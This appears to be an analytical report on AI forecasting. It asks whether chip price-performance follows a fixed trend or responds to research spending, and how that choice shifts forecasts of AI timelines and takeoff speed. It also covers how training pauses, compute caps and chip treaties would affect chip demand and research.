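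Recent estimates of the learning rate in processor factories vary widely. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate around 22% in their February 2026 revision. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of the earlier version, gives only 3.4%, or 4.7% if firms also learn from their other products. The higher estimate depends on including learning from production in other countries, and Goldberg and colleagues find much smaller effects without it. They add that this cross-border learning may include better equipment from suppliers, such as the machines that print circuits onto chips. In that case, some of the 22% attributed to production is the result of the suppliers' research.

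### The same choice in climate models

Climate economists faced this choice when they modelled the cost of clean energy. Suppose a clean technology costs twice as much as the fossil fuel it would replace. If its cost falls by 7% a year regardless of policy, it will be competitive in under ten years, and the lowest-cost plan in the model will be to wait. If its cost instead falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, it will need just over three doublings to become competitive, however long they take. The lowest-cost plan will then be to buy early, because early purchases make later ones cheaper.

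Lafond and colleagues describe a trade-off between investing now and waiting for technologies to improve on their own. Nordhaus worried that an inflated learning rate biases a model towards whichever technologies are assumed to have fast learning. The wartime results suggest that early purchases do lower costs, but by less than a simple experience curve predicts. Lafond and colleagues also warn that the effect differs greatly between products, so a subsidy makes sense only where costs have historically fallen with experience.

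### The AI boom as a live test

Nagy and colleagues described the ideal test in a thought experiment about solar panels. If production suddenly started to grow faster, Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster too, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. The market for AI chips has come close to this experiment since late 2022. Quarterly spending on them rose 16-fold in under three years, mainly because buyers expected more from AI and not because chips had suddenly become cheap.

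Research spending rose much less than sales. The table gives figures from the annual reports of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Nvidia's figures are for the financial years ending in January 2023 and January 2025.

| Company | Revenue, 2022 | Revenue, 2024 | Research, 2022 | Research, 2024 | Research growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $27 billion | $130 billion | $7.3 billion | $12.9 billion | 33% |
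| TSMC | NT$2.26 trillion | NT$2.89 trillion | NT$163 billion | NT$204 billion | 12% |
| ASML | €21.2 billion | €28.3 billion | €3.3 billion | €4.3 billion | 15% |

Nvidia's revenue grew almost fivefold, but its research budget did not double, so research fell from 27% of revenue to 10%. A model that sets research at a fixed share of revenue would have predicted a budget of about $35 billion. The three companies' combined research spending, converted to dollars, rose by roughly 21% a year before inflation. After inflation, the growth rate is close to the 17% Davidson expected once companies recognised the value of advanced AI.

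Growth of this size would not yet distinguish a research law from a fixed trend. In the earlier example, a year's research adds 5% to the historical total and r is 5.2. If budgets start to grow by 17% a year, growth in FLOP per dollar rises from 26% to about 35% a year after three years. It averages about 31% over that period, compared with 32% under Cotra's fixed trend. Epoch AI (2026) still gave a higher measured rate than either, 49% a year, in its November update, but the 90% interval is 30 percentage points wide, far too wide to detect a difference of one point.

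In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly purchases of computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold a year from early 2023 to late 2024, and 2.8-fold in 2025. Given that growth, an experience curve with a 20% learning rate predicts that FLOP per dollar should have grown by roughly 40% to 60% a year in both periods, depending on how much capacity the industry had shipped before 2023.

| Period | Experience curve at 20% | Cotra's fixed trend | Measured |
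|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to late 2024 | 40–60% a year | 32% a year | 21% a year |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 40–60% a year | 32% a year | 80% a year |

Neither rule predicts the jump that came with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. FLOP per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the whole period, or 40% a year from the first quarter to the last. A trend fitted through every quarter gives 49% a year. Both figures are closer to the experience curve than to Cotra's trend, but the comparison makes the experience curve look more accurate than it is. The curve measures output in units of computation, so better chips raise output even if buyers spend the same amount. Some of the output growth used to predict the rise in FLOP per dollar is therefore a result of that rise.

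Whether price-performance growth has sped up depends on the baseline. The recent rate of 49% a year is much faster than Davidson's figure of 28% for GPUs from 2006 to 2022, but about the same as the rate for Nvidia's chips in the six or so years before the boom. Those chips improved about 37-fold per dollar between 2016 and 2025, and removing the 2.5-fold gain since early 2023 leaves roughly 15-fold, or about 50% a year. This calculation is rough because it mixes the prices of individual chips with an average over all purchases. A 32-bit series such as the one from Our World in Data would not settle the question, because it would miss any gains that the boom brought at lower precision.

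New chips take years to develop, so it is too early to judge how the AI boom's research spending has affected hardware progress. The H100 dominated sales in the first part of the boom, but Nvidia announced it in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the boom's research money did not fund its development. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and much of the work on it probably also came before research budgets surged. Price-performance up to 2025 therefore mostly reflects older research. The effect of the larger budgets should appear in chips that reach buyers in the second half of the decade.

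Prices understate past technical progress when mark-ups rise. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to about 75% in the year to January 2025, meaning that production costs fell from about 35 cents to 25 cents per dollar of sales. If the margin had stayed at 65%, the same production costs would have meant prices about 29% lower and 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar. The margin covers the whole company, so it is only a rough guide to AI chips, but it suggests that production costs per FLOP fell faster than prices did.

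The error could later go in the opposite direction. In the memory-chip market, the first firm to sell a new generation had a monopoly and charged a large mark-up, which shrank as up to 20 competitors entered. If rivals force Nvidia to cut its margins while cumulative output is rising, a forecaster who looks only at prices could mistake the price cuts for learning. To avoid this, a modeller needs estimates of production cost, or at least a correction for margins.

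A slump in chip spending would be a better test than further growth, just as the fall in wartime production helped separate the effects of experience from those of time. If research budgets fell for several years and FLOP per dollar kept rising at its old rate well after chips designed before the cuts had sold out, that would be strong evidence for a fixed trend. A slowdown starting a few years after the cuts would favour a research law.

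## How the choice changes forecast dates and takeoff speed

Forecasters can estimate how much the hardware assumption matters even if they can't yet tell from past data whether research spending drives chip progress. Changing that assumption alone barely moves the forecast date of a milestone three years away, but it can move the date of one 15 years away by several years. Comparing published forecasts is less informative because models that treat hardware differently also differ in many other ways.

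### Biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model

In 2023 Davidson compared his Full Takeoff Model, in which spending and AI labour drive hardware progress, with Cotra's biological anchors, in which FLOP per dollar follows a fixed trend. Open Philanthropy's summary of his work gives dates for three assumptions about the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The second column shows how much more effective compute is needed to train this AI than to train AI that can do 20% of those tasks.

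| Training compute needed (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 1,000× | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 10,000× | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10³⁹ | 1,000,000× | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

The summary lists an eight-year difference for the last row, but the two dates in that row are twelve years apart, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.

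These dates are outdated as forecasts. According to AI Futures Project, the Full Takeoff Model predicted 2040 with Davidson's settings, but gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth of compute and algorithms since then. The 2040 figure probably differs from the table's 2044 because it assumes AI systems can make up for smaller training runs by thinking longer, which makes Davidson's best guess about five years earlier. New data on the inputs therefore moved the forecast by roughly a decade, more than the six years between the two models in the table's middle row.

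Davidson says about six years of the difference from biological anchors comes from AI speeding up progress before it can do everything, and another two from faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run. These add up to more than the difference in the middle row, presumably because the Full Takeoff Model also includes some factors that delay AI. The six years combine AI's effects on algorithms, chips and economic growth, and Davidson gives no separate figure for chips.

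The milestones also differ. Cotra forecast transformative AI, while Davidson forecast AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. He assumed that training this AI takes ten times as much effective compute as training transformative AI. In Cotra's forecast, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes about four years once training budgets reach their cap. Using the same milestone for both models would therefore widen the gap in the middle row from six years to about ten. Davidson's medians over the whole range of training requirements are also ten years apart, at 2043 for his model and 2053 for biological anchors.

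The gap in the second column grows from row to row along with the difference, so the table does not show on its own that endogenous progress matters more in longer forecasts. For a given final requirement, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of tasks sooner and then has longer to speed up research. This would bring the final date forward even if chips improved on a fixed trend.

None of the runs in Open Philanthropy's summary changes only the hardware assumption. To isolate its effect, a modeller would replace the hardware research equation in the Full Takeoff Model with Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time and leave everything else unchanged, including AI's effect on algorithms.

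### How much of a faster takeoff comes from chips

The summary isolates the effect of automation on takeoff speed. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does no research and adds nothing to economic output, and about 5 years if it does research and adds to output. The median over many runs with varied inputs is shorter, at 3 years, mainly because those runs have a smaller average gap and often assume that research is easier to automate than other work.

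A simple model in one of Davidson's footnotes reproduces most of the drop from 12 to 5. Let x be the share of the distance to full automation that remains, falling from 1 to 0. Without automation, progress has a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. With automation the speed is 1/x, since people concentrate on the tasks that remain. The time for the last stretch f is then

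f²/2

which is 0.32 for f = 0.8. Automation makes takeoff 2.5 times faster in this model, close to the result of the simulations. Nothing in the argument refers to chips. It applies to any research that AI helps with, so the drop from 12 to 5 years does not show that hardware progress needs to be endogenous for a fast takeoff.

Comparing the doubling times of FLOP per dollar given earlier with those of algorithms and world output gives a rough idea of how much chips contribute.

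| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Interpolating between the rows for Davidson's model gives about 3.4 doublings of FLOP per dollar between ten years and two years before full automation. Cotra's fixed trend gives almost the same number, 3.2. If the last row's rate holds through the final year, Davidson's model adds about five more doublings in the last two years, while Cotra's trend adds fewer than one. By full automation, chips in Davidson's model provide about 20 times as many FLOP per dollar as they would on Cotra's trend.

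With the fixed trend, algorithms would have to make up that factor of 20, which would take about ten months at the final doubling time of 0.2 years. On this estimate, switching off endogenous hardware progress would lengthen the median takeoff from about three years to nearly four and delay full automation by about a year. The estimate is crude because the medians in each row come from different simulation runs. The delay could be longer, because worse chips would run fewer AI researchers and so slow algorithmic progress too. It could be shorter if manufacturing delays kept new designs out of data centres for longer than the model allows, because much of the late improvement would then arrive after full automation and removing it would change little.

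A delay of about a year is small compared with the rest of the uncertainty. Davidson's 10th and 90th percentiles for takeoff length are 0.8 and 12.5 years. Lowering the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP moves the median date from 2043 to late 2033 and shortens takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

Davidson also varied one input at a time and ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. Training requirements had the largest effect, followed by the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks, the parallelisation exponent λ, and the returns to software research. The seven inputs he lists do not include the returns to hardware research, r. One reason may be that r is less uncertain for hardware than for software, where his range includes values too low for progress to accelerate. The ranking covers only takeoff speed, and an input that matters little during a three-year takeoff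 can matter more for the date when takeoff begins, especially if that date is decades away.

### Changing only the research budget

The following calculation is this report's own and isolates the effect of research spending on FLOP per dollar. It uses Davidson's r of 5.2 and starts with cumulative research spending growing at 5.4% a year. If the old trend continues, cumulative spending keeps growing at that rate, and FLOP per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. In the alternative, annual research spending starts to grow at 17% a year, Davidson's figure for the period after wake-up. AI does none of the research in either case, and all growth rates are continuous.

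If cumulative spending is 1 at the start, then after t years of faster growth it is

1 + (0.054/0.17) × (e^(0.17t) − 1)

and FLOP per dollar has grown by this number raised to the power 5.2. After three years cumulative spending has reached 1.21, compared with 1.18 on the old trend. Price-performance is 2.7 times its starting value instead of 2.3. After ten years cumulative spending has reached 2.42 instead of 1.72, and price-performance has grown 99-fold instead of 17-fold.

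These figures assume that λ is 1. Smaller values weaken the response, even if r stays at 5.2.

| Years | Old trend | 17% growth, λ = 1 | 17% growth, λ = 0.4 | 17% growth, λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3× | 2.7× | 2.5× | 2.4× |
| 5 | 4.1× | 6.3× | 4.8× | 4.3× |
| 10 | 17× | 99× | 33× | 21× |
| 15 | 67× | 3,300× | 330× | 115× |

After three years, the choice between a fixed trend and a research law changes FLOP per dollar by at most 17%, which is less than the difference between one current chip and another. After 15 years, it changes the result by a factor of 1.7 to 49, depending on λ. Past data barely constrain λ, so a forecaster who uses a research law for a long forecast replaces an uncertain doubling time with an uncertain λ.

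Forecast dates move less than FLOP per dollar does, because training compute also depends on budgets and algorithms. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every year and training budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, close to recent rates. If research spending accelerates, a milestone three years away on the old hardware trend then arrives less than four weeks earlier, even with a λ of 1. Hardware matters more when budgets and algorithmic efficiency grow more slowly. If algorithms take three years to double in efficiency and budgets grow by 3% a year, as in Cotra's forecast after the spending cap, the same milestone arrives three months earlier. A milestone 15 years away arrives after 11 years, or after about 13 if λ is 0.4.

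The hardware assumption therefore mostly affects the later dates in a forecast's probability distribution. Davidson's 80th percentile for full automation was 2070, almost half a century after he published it. In model runs that last that long, training budgets eventually stop growing much faster than the economy, and cheaper chips then account for a large part of the remaining progress.

### Models that take compute as given

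In recent models, AI affects algorithmic progress but not hardware progress. The most detailed example is AI Futures Project's model of December 2025, which simulates how AI automates first coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The leading developer's compute follows a projection whose growth can slow over time but does not depend on what AI does in the model, so the model leaves out the possibility that AI designs better chips or helps build more of them.

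The projected series still affects the dates. The median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers, is about five years later than in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model. About one year of that comes from slower projected growth in compute and in the number of researchers. Another year comes from counting the compute researchers need for experiments. Both changes concern the quantity of compute, and the model would give the same dates whether higher spending or cheaper chips produced the series.

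Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, adjusts the model's output partly because it leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland raises the model's probability that superintelligence follows full coding automation within three years from 43% to 60%, but raises the probability for one year only from 26% to 30%. This pattern fits the manufacturing delays described earlier, because AI-designed chips would have little time to arrive in a one-year takeoff but could matter in a three-year one.

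AI's effects on the compute supply would matter most if better algorithms alone could not sustain an acceleration. With the model's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In many of the others, AI reaches superintelligence only with more compute, so some slow takeoffs could become faster in a model that let AI increase the compute supply. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts the model's finding that later timelines go with slower takeoffs. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because so much compute would exist by then.

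Later versions changed other parts of the model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of new measurements of coding ability, not of compute. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on programmers' productivity and on AI revenue. It also accounted for developers having to train a new model before benefiting from better algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The main changes it lists do not include AI's effect on chips.

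In November, the forecast dates moved much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Under even their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of reaching that level was less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

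The hardware assumption hardly matters at that range. One year after research spending accelerates in the calculation above, FLOP per dollar is less than 2% above its old trend. The model's large error in 2026 also concerned AI's effect on research at AI companies, so a better equation for chip prices would not have corrected it. The hardware assumption matters more in forecasts with long tails. In August, Lifland's distribution for an Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in June 2027 and its 90th in October 2070, and a forecaster could ignore chip research only at the earlier date.

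### When compute growth slows

A model that takes compute as given can still show what happens if compute grows more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how slower growth would affect METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

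They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve according to the same kind of research law that Davidson applies to chips. Their research input is the compute used for experiments, not money or labour. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the law's steady state gives

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + s) × growth of compute

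where e is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and s is the return to algorithmic research. Since time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that e is constant. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. But the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

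The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later, after more years of slow growth. If larger models keep falling below the straight line, the delays get longer. For example, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

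Whitfill and colleagues assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so their slowdown comes entirely from spending. With endogenous progress, weaker demand could also slow chip research. If chip research budgets stopped growing in 2028, then under the research law with a λ of 1, FLOP per dollar would be only about 15% below the old trend in 2033 but about two-thirds below it by 2043. The 2033 date would move little. The fixed trend is a reasonable simplification for their nearer milestones but makes the distant ones look too early.

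In Whitfill and colleagues' model, cheaper chips also improve algorithms, because they allow more experiments. Hardware progress therefore matters more than in Cotra's model, where algorithms improve with the date and a 1% improvement in FLOP per dollar adds 1% to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues' appendix cites an estimate of about 0.95 for s at OpenAI, which implies that the same improvement eventually adds nearly 2%. If human researchers provide about two-thirds of the research input, a case the appendix also considers, the total is closer to 1.3%.

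Whitfill and colleagues' weakest assumption is that AI labour cannot speed up algorithmic research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge this limit, and METR's 2026 estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up such research. Their dates are best read as showing how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress if AI contributed little to research.

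The slowdown had also not begun by late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, nevertheless expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

### Progress that comes mostly from algorithms

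If most progress comes from algorithms, a forecaster might conclude that chip prices matter little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. At the price-performance of AI chips sold in late 2025, about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $36 million in chips. A company of Anthropic's size could afford far larger runs, so the price of computation probably did not limit these models.

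But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if developers use most of their compute to find better algorithms and run AI systems, and relatively little for the final training run. A forecaster who counts only the compute in the largest run would then understate the effect of cheaper chips. It is better to count a developer's total compute and include part of it in the equation for algorithmic progress, as AI Futures Project's model and Whitfill and colleagues' study do.

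Researchers still disagree about how far algorithms could advance without more compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress could keep accelerating even if training runs don't grow much, as AI takes over more algorithmic research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But some algorithms help only at large scale. A technique might cut training costs by a tenth in a small run and by three-quarters in a large one, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but guesses that the effect is small, since AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. He asks the companies to publish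 the data that would settle the question.

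## What a pause does to the demand for chips

Forecasters who assume that hardware keeps improving during a pause also assume that someone will keep paying for chip research. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) notes that the overhang argument depends on progress in the input (hardware, in AI's case) continuing as if the pause had never happened. This is plausible when the paused activity buys little of the input, but less so for AI, which is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs.

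A pause can reduce current chip sales, expected future sales, or both, and expected sales matter more for research. As Nvidia's sales boomed, research fell from 27% to 10% of its revenue, so sales could drop by more than 60% before the same research budget took up 27% again. A company in that position can keep its researchers through a bad year or two if it expects customers to return, but it has reason to cut research even while current sales are good if it expects them to stay away. New fabs also depend on expected sales, because a leading-edge fab has a lead time of four to five years.

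### A delay of weeks at one company

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. Smaller-scale research continues.

Even a far more drastic six-week halt would barely affect chip demand. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity left all its chips idle for that long, the world would lose about 1% of a year's computation. Anthropic can instead use its chips for other research and for serving customers. It also has little reason to cancel orders, because data centres take one to two years to build and the chips it orders now will mostly serve later models. If it did give up some chips, other buyers would probably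 take them, since chip production was already a bottleneck in 2026. Sales, expected sales, research budgets and fab plans should stay about the same, so a model with endogenous hardware progress should give nearly the same chip prices as one with a fixed trend.

Anthropic also announced that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which could matter more for chip demand. A long pause could hold back the company's revenue and eventually its chip purchases, although customers can still use its existing models or switch to a rival's.

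Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint that covers several at once. If only one developer holds back, most chip demand remains however long the restraint lasts, because its competitors keep buying.

### A cap on training that leaves inference free

Governments could cap training at every company but leave inference, the running of existing models, unrestricted. This would free few chips if the cap stopped only large training runs and let experiments continue, and many more if it banned all research into more capable AI. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, would use only about 0.3% of a year's capacity of all AI hardware, assuming that capacity is 10²⁹ FLOP at peak speed and the run achieves a third of peak.

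AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) includes a strict and a milder version of this kind of pause. In the strict version, US companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. In the milder one, they must use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable.

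AI companies do not routinely publish how they divide their compute, so forecasters have to estimate the share that a pause would free. AI Futures Project expects the proposed 70% minimum for outside customers to reduce the compute that companies spend on research, which suggests that leading US developers now use a smaller share for those customers. If so, a complete halt to their research would free more than 30% of their compute. It would free a smaller share of the world's compute, because many chip owners do not develop frontier models.

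For chip demand, the useful distinction is between serving outside customers and all other uses of chips. The usual division into training and inference can mislead because developers also run models internally to generate training data and help with research. This work counts as inference but would stop if the research stopped.

Freed chips reduce sales of new ones, because owners can use them to serve customers before buying more. Suppose that nobody buys chips while existing ones stand idle, and that 30% of chips wear out each year. If research used a share s of all compute and then stops, customers fill the surviving chips after

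t = ln[1/(1 − s)] / (g + 0.3) years

where g is the continuous growth rate of customers' use.

| Share of compute freed | Months without new purchases if customer use grows 50% a year | Months if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 6 |
| 60% | 16 | 11 |
| 80% | 27 | 19 |

In the second row of this example, sales fall to zero for six to nine months, because buyers want chips mainly to expand their stock. Subtracting research's share from demand would give a fall of only 40%. A real slump would be milder than in the example, because some owners would have no spare chips, others would honour existing orders, and cheaper inference would attract customers sooner.

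Sales then recover, but they stay below their old path. If customers' use grows as fast as total compute would have grown, the lasting loss equals the share of compute that research used. A chipmaker that expected this could keep most of its research going through the slump. A backlog of orders might hide the slump entirely if research used 20% of compute, but companies would probably postpone new fabs if it used 60%.

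The milder version of the proposal could even give companies a reason to buy more chips. A company that used 40 of every 100 chips for capabilities research could now use only five. To keep the same research capacity, it would need eight times as many chips and paying customers for 70% of them. Few companies could do that, but every new data centre would still add some research capacity, so companies would keep some competitive reason to expand.

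### How far demand would fall

People who expect a small overhang argue that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that AI progress needs, including better chips, more factories and new researchers. They cite past chip shortages as evidence. If manufacturers expanded too cautiously to meet demand during a boom, they would be even more cautious once their largest customers cut back. Their opponents respond that the shortages could have other explanations, such as limits on how fast companies can build factories, or a dominant seller holding back output to keep prices high.

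If physical limits cause the shortage, a moderate fall in demand shortens the queue without reducing sales. For example, if buyers want 30% more chips than factories can make, demand can fall by 23% before any chip goes unsold. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) gives some support to this explanation. It finds that a lack of skilled people limits how fast chip manufacturing can grow over the next decade, although it still considers a large expansion plausible. But a very large fall in demand would reduce sales however long the queue was, and skilled people who left the industry during a long slump would be hard to replace.

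Opponents also point out that video games paid for graphics processors long before the AI boom. Nvidia's research budget in 2022, before the boom, gives a rough idea of how much research its older markets could support. It was 43% smaller than the 2024 budget. If the whole industry cut research spending by that proportion, growth in FLOP per dollar would fall, under the research law described earlier, from 27.5% a year to about 16% if λ is 1, or to about 25% if λ is 0.14.

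On these figures, Nvidia's older markets could pay for substantial progress, though not for as much research as during the boom. The calculation probably overstates what gamers alone would support, since Nvidia's 2022 revenue already included AI chips. Graphics research would also do less to improve the parts that distinguish AI chips from other chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

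Rival buyers would matter most if only one country paused. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so Chinese developers would have good reason to keep buying chips. But US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Much of the remaining spending on chips would therefore fund research at Chinese companies such as Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC, and less would reach Nvidia and TSMC.

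Timing also favours the opponents, at least in a short pause. New chips take years to develop, so a three-year pause could end before smaller research budgets had much effect on the chips available. But purchases can fall within months. In a short pause, weaker demand therefore affects the compute stock more than it affects FLOP per dollar, though the effect on FLOP per dollar grows as the pause continues.

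### Treaties that cover chip factories

The two most detailed international proposals treat chips very differently. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models. Inspectors would track new AI chips from fabrication to installation, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also cap annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest expansion.

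Such a cap would cut production sharply. At the recent pace of quarterly additions, the compute stock grows about 2.5-fold a year. If 30% of it also wears out each year, buyers are adding capacity at an annual rate of about 122% of the stock, with 92 points going to growth and 30 to replacement. Replacement alone would need only about a quarter of current production.

The draft also restricts research on making and designing better AI chips. MIRI is concerned about verification, since more efficient chips use less electricity and would make a secret data centre easier to hide. A new international body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Where it prohibited research, a model should set the research budget to zero, whatever the demand for chips. However, AI chip research would be hard to separate from other chip research, because some of the processes that make AI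 chips also make smartphone chips. If phone makers could keep paying for better manufacturing, AI chips might benefit later.

Such a deep cut in production would also leave factories with spare capacity unless they closed or switched to other chips, and a country that left the treaty could use that capacity again. In the 2026 conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that allowing chips to exist could help a country break the agreement and build superintelligence faster. If governments dismantled existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, mainly so that people can go on using AI that they consider safe.

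AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents a scenario of what its writers think governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a contributor's account, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. Factories keep producing chips, but these may go only to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies resume training more capable models in the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both governments raise together.

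In this scenario, chipmakers have good reason to expect more sales. The critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The second increase means growth of about 93% a year for seven years. Astral Codex Ten counts better chips and algorithms among the main threats to the deal, because a dangerous AI might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Its contributor thinks governments could slow this progress with little sacrifice, but that stopping it entirely might take authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

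The plan also addresses chips outside the monitored data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might set a tradable limit on it or require designs that cannot train AI. Either measure would weaken the link between demand for graphics and the supply of chips that can train AI.

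| Proposal | Production of AI chips | Research on better AI chips | Likely demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Continues under inspection, with a possible annual cap | Monitored or prohibited | Mostly replacement |
| *AI 2040* | Continues under joint control | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Grows very fast |
| *How to pace the US frontier* | No limit among its main proposals | No limit among its main proposals | Depends on outside customers and required safety research |

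AI Futures Project recognises that a long agreement could leave a lot of compute that nobody uses to advance AI, which it calls "dry tinder". *AI 2040* therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side places data centres where the other could destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could encourage a government to strike first or to use its chips before it loses them. The threat would also make data centres a riskier investment, so private buyers might want fewer chips unless governments covered the risk. Destroying data centres would remove the compute stock without undoing progress in FLOP per dollar, so if the factories survived, buyers could replace the lost chips with better ones.

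### A ban that investors believe

An open-ended ban affects chip research mainly by changing what investors expect. If they think the ban has a 20% chance of ending in any given year, they would expect a chip that takes two years to develop to have a 36% chance of reaching the market after the ban, and a fab that takes five years to build to have a 67% chance. If they put the yearly chance at only 5%, these figures fall to 10% and 23%. Investors would probably cancel projects that depend on frontier training, even if the ban turned out to last only three years.

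If a pause in training has a credible end date three years away, a fab that opens in five years loses no sales to it. The fab's owners might even build it sooner to prepare for the rush when training resumes. Two three-year pauses can therefore lead to quite different hardware, depending on how long investors initially expected them to last.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect a ban to last. The coalition that passed the ban will still exist when it comes up for renewal, while the industry opposing it will have less money and influence. Governments also tend to keep some restrictions when they lift a ban. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and the rules remain tighter than they were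 before 1974.

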